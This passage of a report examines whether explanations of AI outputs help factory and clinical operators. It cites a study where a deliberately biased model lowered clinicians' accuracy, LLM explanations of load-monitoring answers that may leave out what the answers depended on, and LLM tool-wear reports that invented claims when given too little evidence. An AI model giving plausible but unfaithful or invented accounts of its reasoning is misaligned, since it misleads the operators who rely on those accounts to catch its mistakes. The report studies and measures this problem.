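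*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) included a model built to be wrong. In the study, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with breathing failure from written cases and X-rays. They were right 73.0 percent of the time without help.

| Help given | Change in accuracy, answer only | Change in accuracy, answer and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
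| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps should have exposed the biased model, since they could highlight parts of the image unrelated to the diagnosis. They recovered only about 2 of the 11 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

These findings can be consistent, because the effect of making a network's answers more persuasive depends on how often they are right. Suppose operators accept 80 percent of a network's right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones, and that explanations raise these figures to 90 and 60 percent. If the network is right 90 percent of the time, the share of good decisions rises from 78 to 85 percent. If it is right 60 percent of the time, the share falls from 72 to 70 percent. Many bearing alarms are less reliable than that, so an explanation that only makes operators more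 willing to accept them would lead to worse decisions.

During the trial run, a factory can measure how explanations affect operators' reliance on the network by showing them past cases, including some the network got wrong, with and without explanations. It should count how often they accept right answers and wrong ones. The results would also provide evidence on the duty in European law to keep overseers aware of the risk of relying too much on a system. Asking operators whether they trust the network is a poor substitute. SEISMEC's *Why trust in Workplace AI cannot be built on performance alone* (2026) describes a proposal that workers' trust also depends on fair procedures and on their understanding of the system, but the researchers who proposed this have not yet tested it.

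### Explanations written by language models

Large language models can write a paragraph of plain English for every alarm, which is easier for an operator to read than a heatmap. The paragraph may describe what caused the network's answer, or it may be a plausible story about the machine.

In *Prompting Large Language Models for Training-Free Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a language model both to detect which appliances were on and to explain its answers. They gave it meter readings, a description of each appliance and its own previous answers. The better of the two models they tested at full scale had an F1 of 0.44 on an unseen American house, compared with 0.73 for a sequence-to-point network. The models date from early 2025, and current ones may well do better.

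The researchers then asked for a reason for each answer. One reason given was that the microwave was on because the power had risen by the amount expected of a microwave. The researchers compared the reasons with the true appliance states and the meter record, and judged most of them "plausible", but gave no count. Like comparing a heatmap with a submeter, this checks whether an explanation fits what happened in the house, not whether it describes how the model reached its answer.

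Other experiments by Xue and colleagues are better evidence of what the model's answers depended on. On one day of data, removing the appliances' power ranges from the prompt cut F1 from 0.59 to 0.30, so explanations that mention power may well be right about the cause. But adding the model's previous answers to the prompt had raised F1 from 0.45 to 0.59, and none of the six published explanations clearly mentions those answers. The closest is the phrase "state remains OFF", which appears in four. The researchers could have tested the explanations by changing the previous answers in the prompt. If the model's answer then changed but its explanation still mentioned only power, the explanation would be incomplete at best.

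In Chen and colleagues' tool-wear system, the neural network grades the tool, and ordinary software assembles a record of the evidence. The record includes the grade, its probability, a random forest's answer and the five features that mattered most. The software finds these features by occlusion, replacing each feature's value with its average. It also decides whether the operator should continue, replace the tool or inspect it. A language model then turns the record into a report but cannot change the decision.

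A script compared every number and statement in the reports with the record, and two of the researchers checked 100 reports by hand. Of 552 reports, 550 passed and the other two were unreadable. When the language model received only the grade and its probability, 228 of the 349 readable reports contained invented claims about features or trends. A supplier that gives a language model only an alarm should expect invented claims too.

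The check shows that the report matches the record, but the record may still misrepresent the network. Several of the ten features are strongly correlated, and occlusion can miss features that duplicate each other. The researchers warn that correlated features can get scores of opposite sign without having opposite effects in the machine.

Of the ten chosen features, the three ranked highest were the average vibration readings on each axis. The average mostly reflects the sensor's offset and slow drift, so the network may partly have been measuring how long the tool had been in use. This could help explain why it did so badly on unseen tools. An operator could read a correct report that the average vibration supported the grade and have no reason to suspect a problem.

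In one published case, the model graded a tool with normal wear as severely worn, and all of the top features supported the wrong grade. The request for human review was the only warning the operator received. An explanation drawn from a model's own evidence will often support the model's output even when that output is wrong.

Three experienced machining engineers rated 100 of the reports without knowing who or what had written them. They scored how confident each report would make them in deciding whether to replace the tool, on a five-point scale. The language model's reports averaged 3.92, compared with 2.98 for a basic template that listed the same facts and 3.58 for a better template that grouped the facts and summarised the trends. Across the four qualities the engineers rated, the better template achieved 59 to 77 percent of the language model's improvement over the basic one. It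 also cannot invent anything, and it produces a report in less than a hundredth of a second, compared with ten seconds for the language model.

The engineers rated reports and did not decide whether to replace real tools, so the higher confidence may not mean better decisions. A factory would do well to start with the template and add a language model only if its own operators catch more of the network's mistakes with it.
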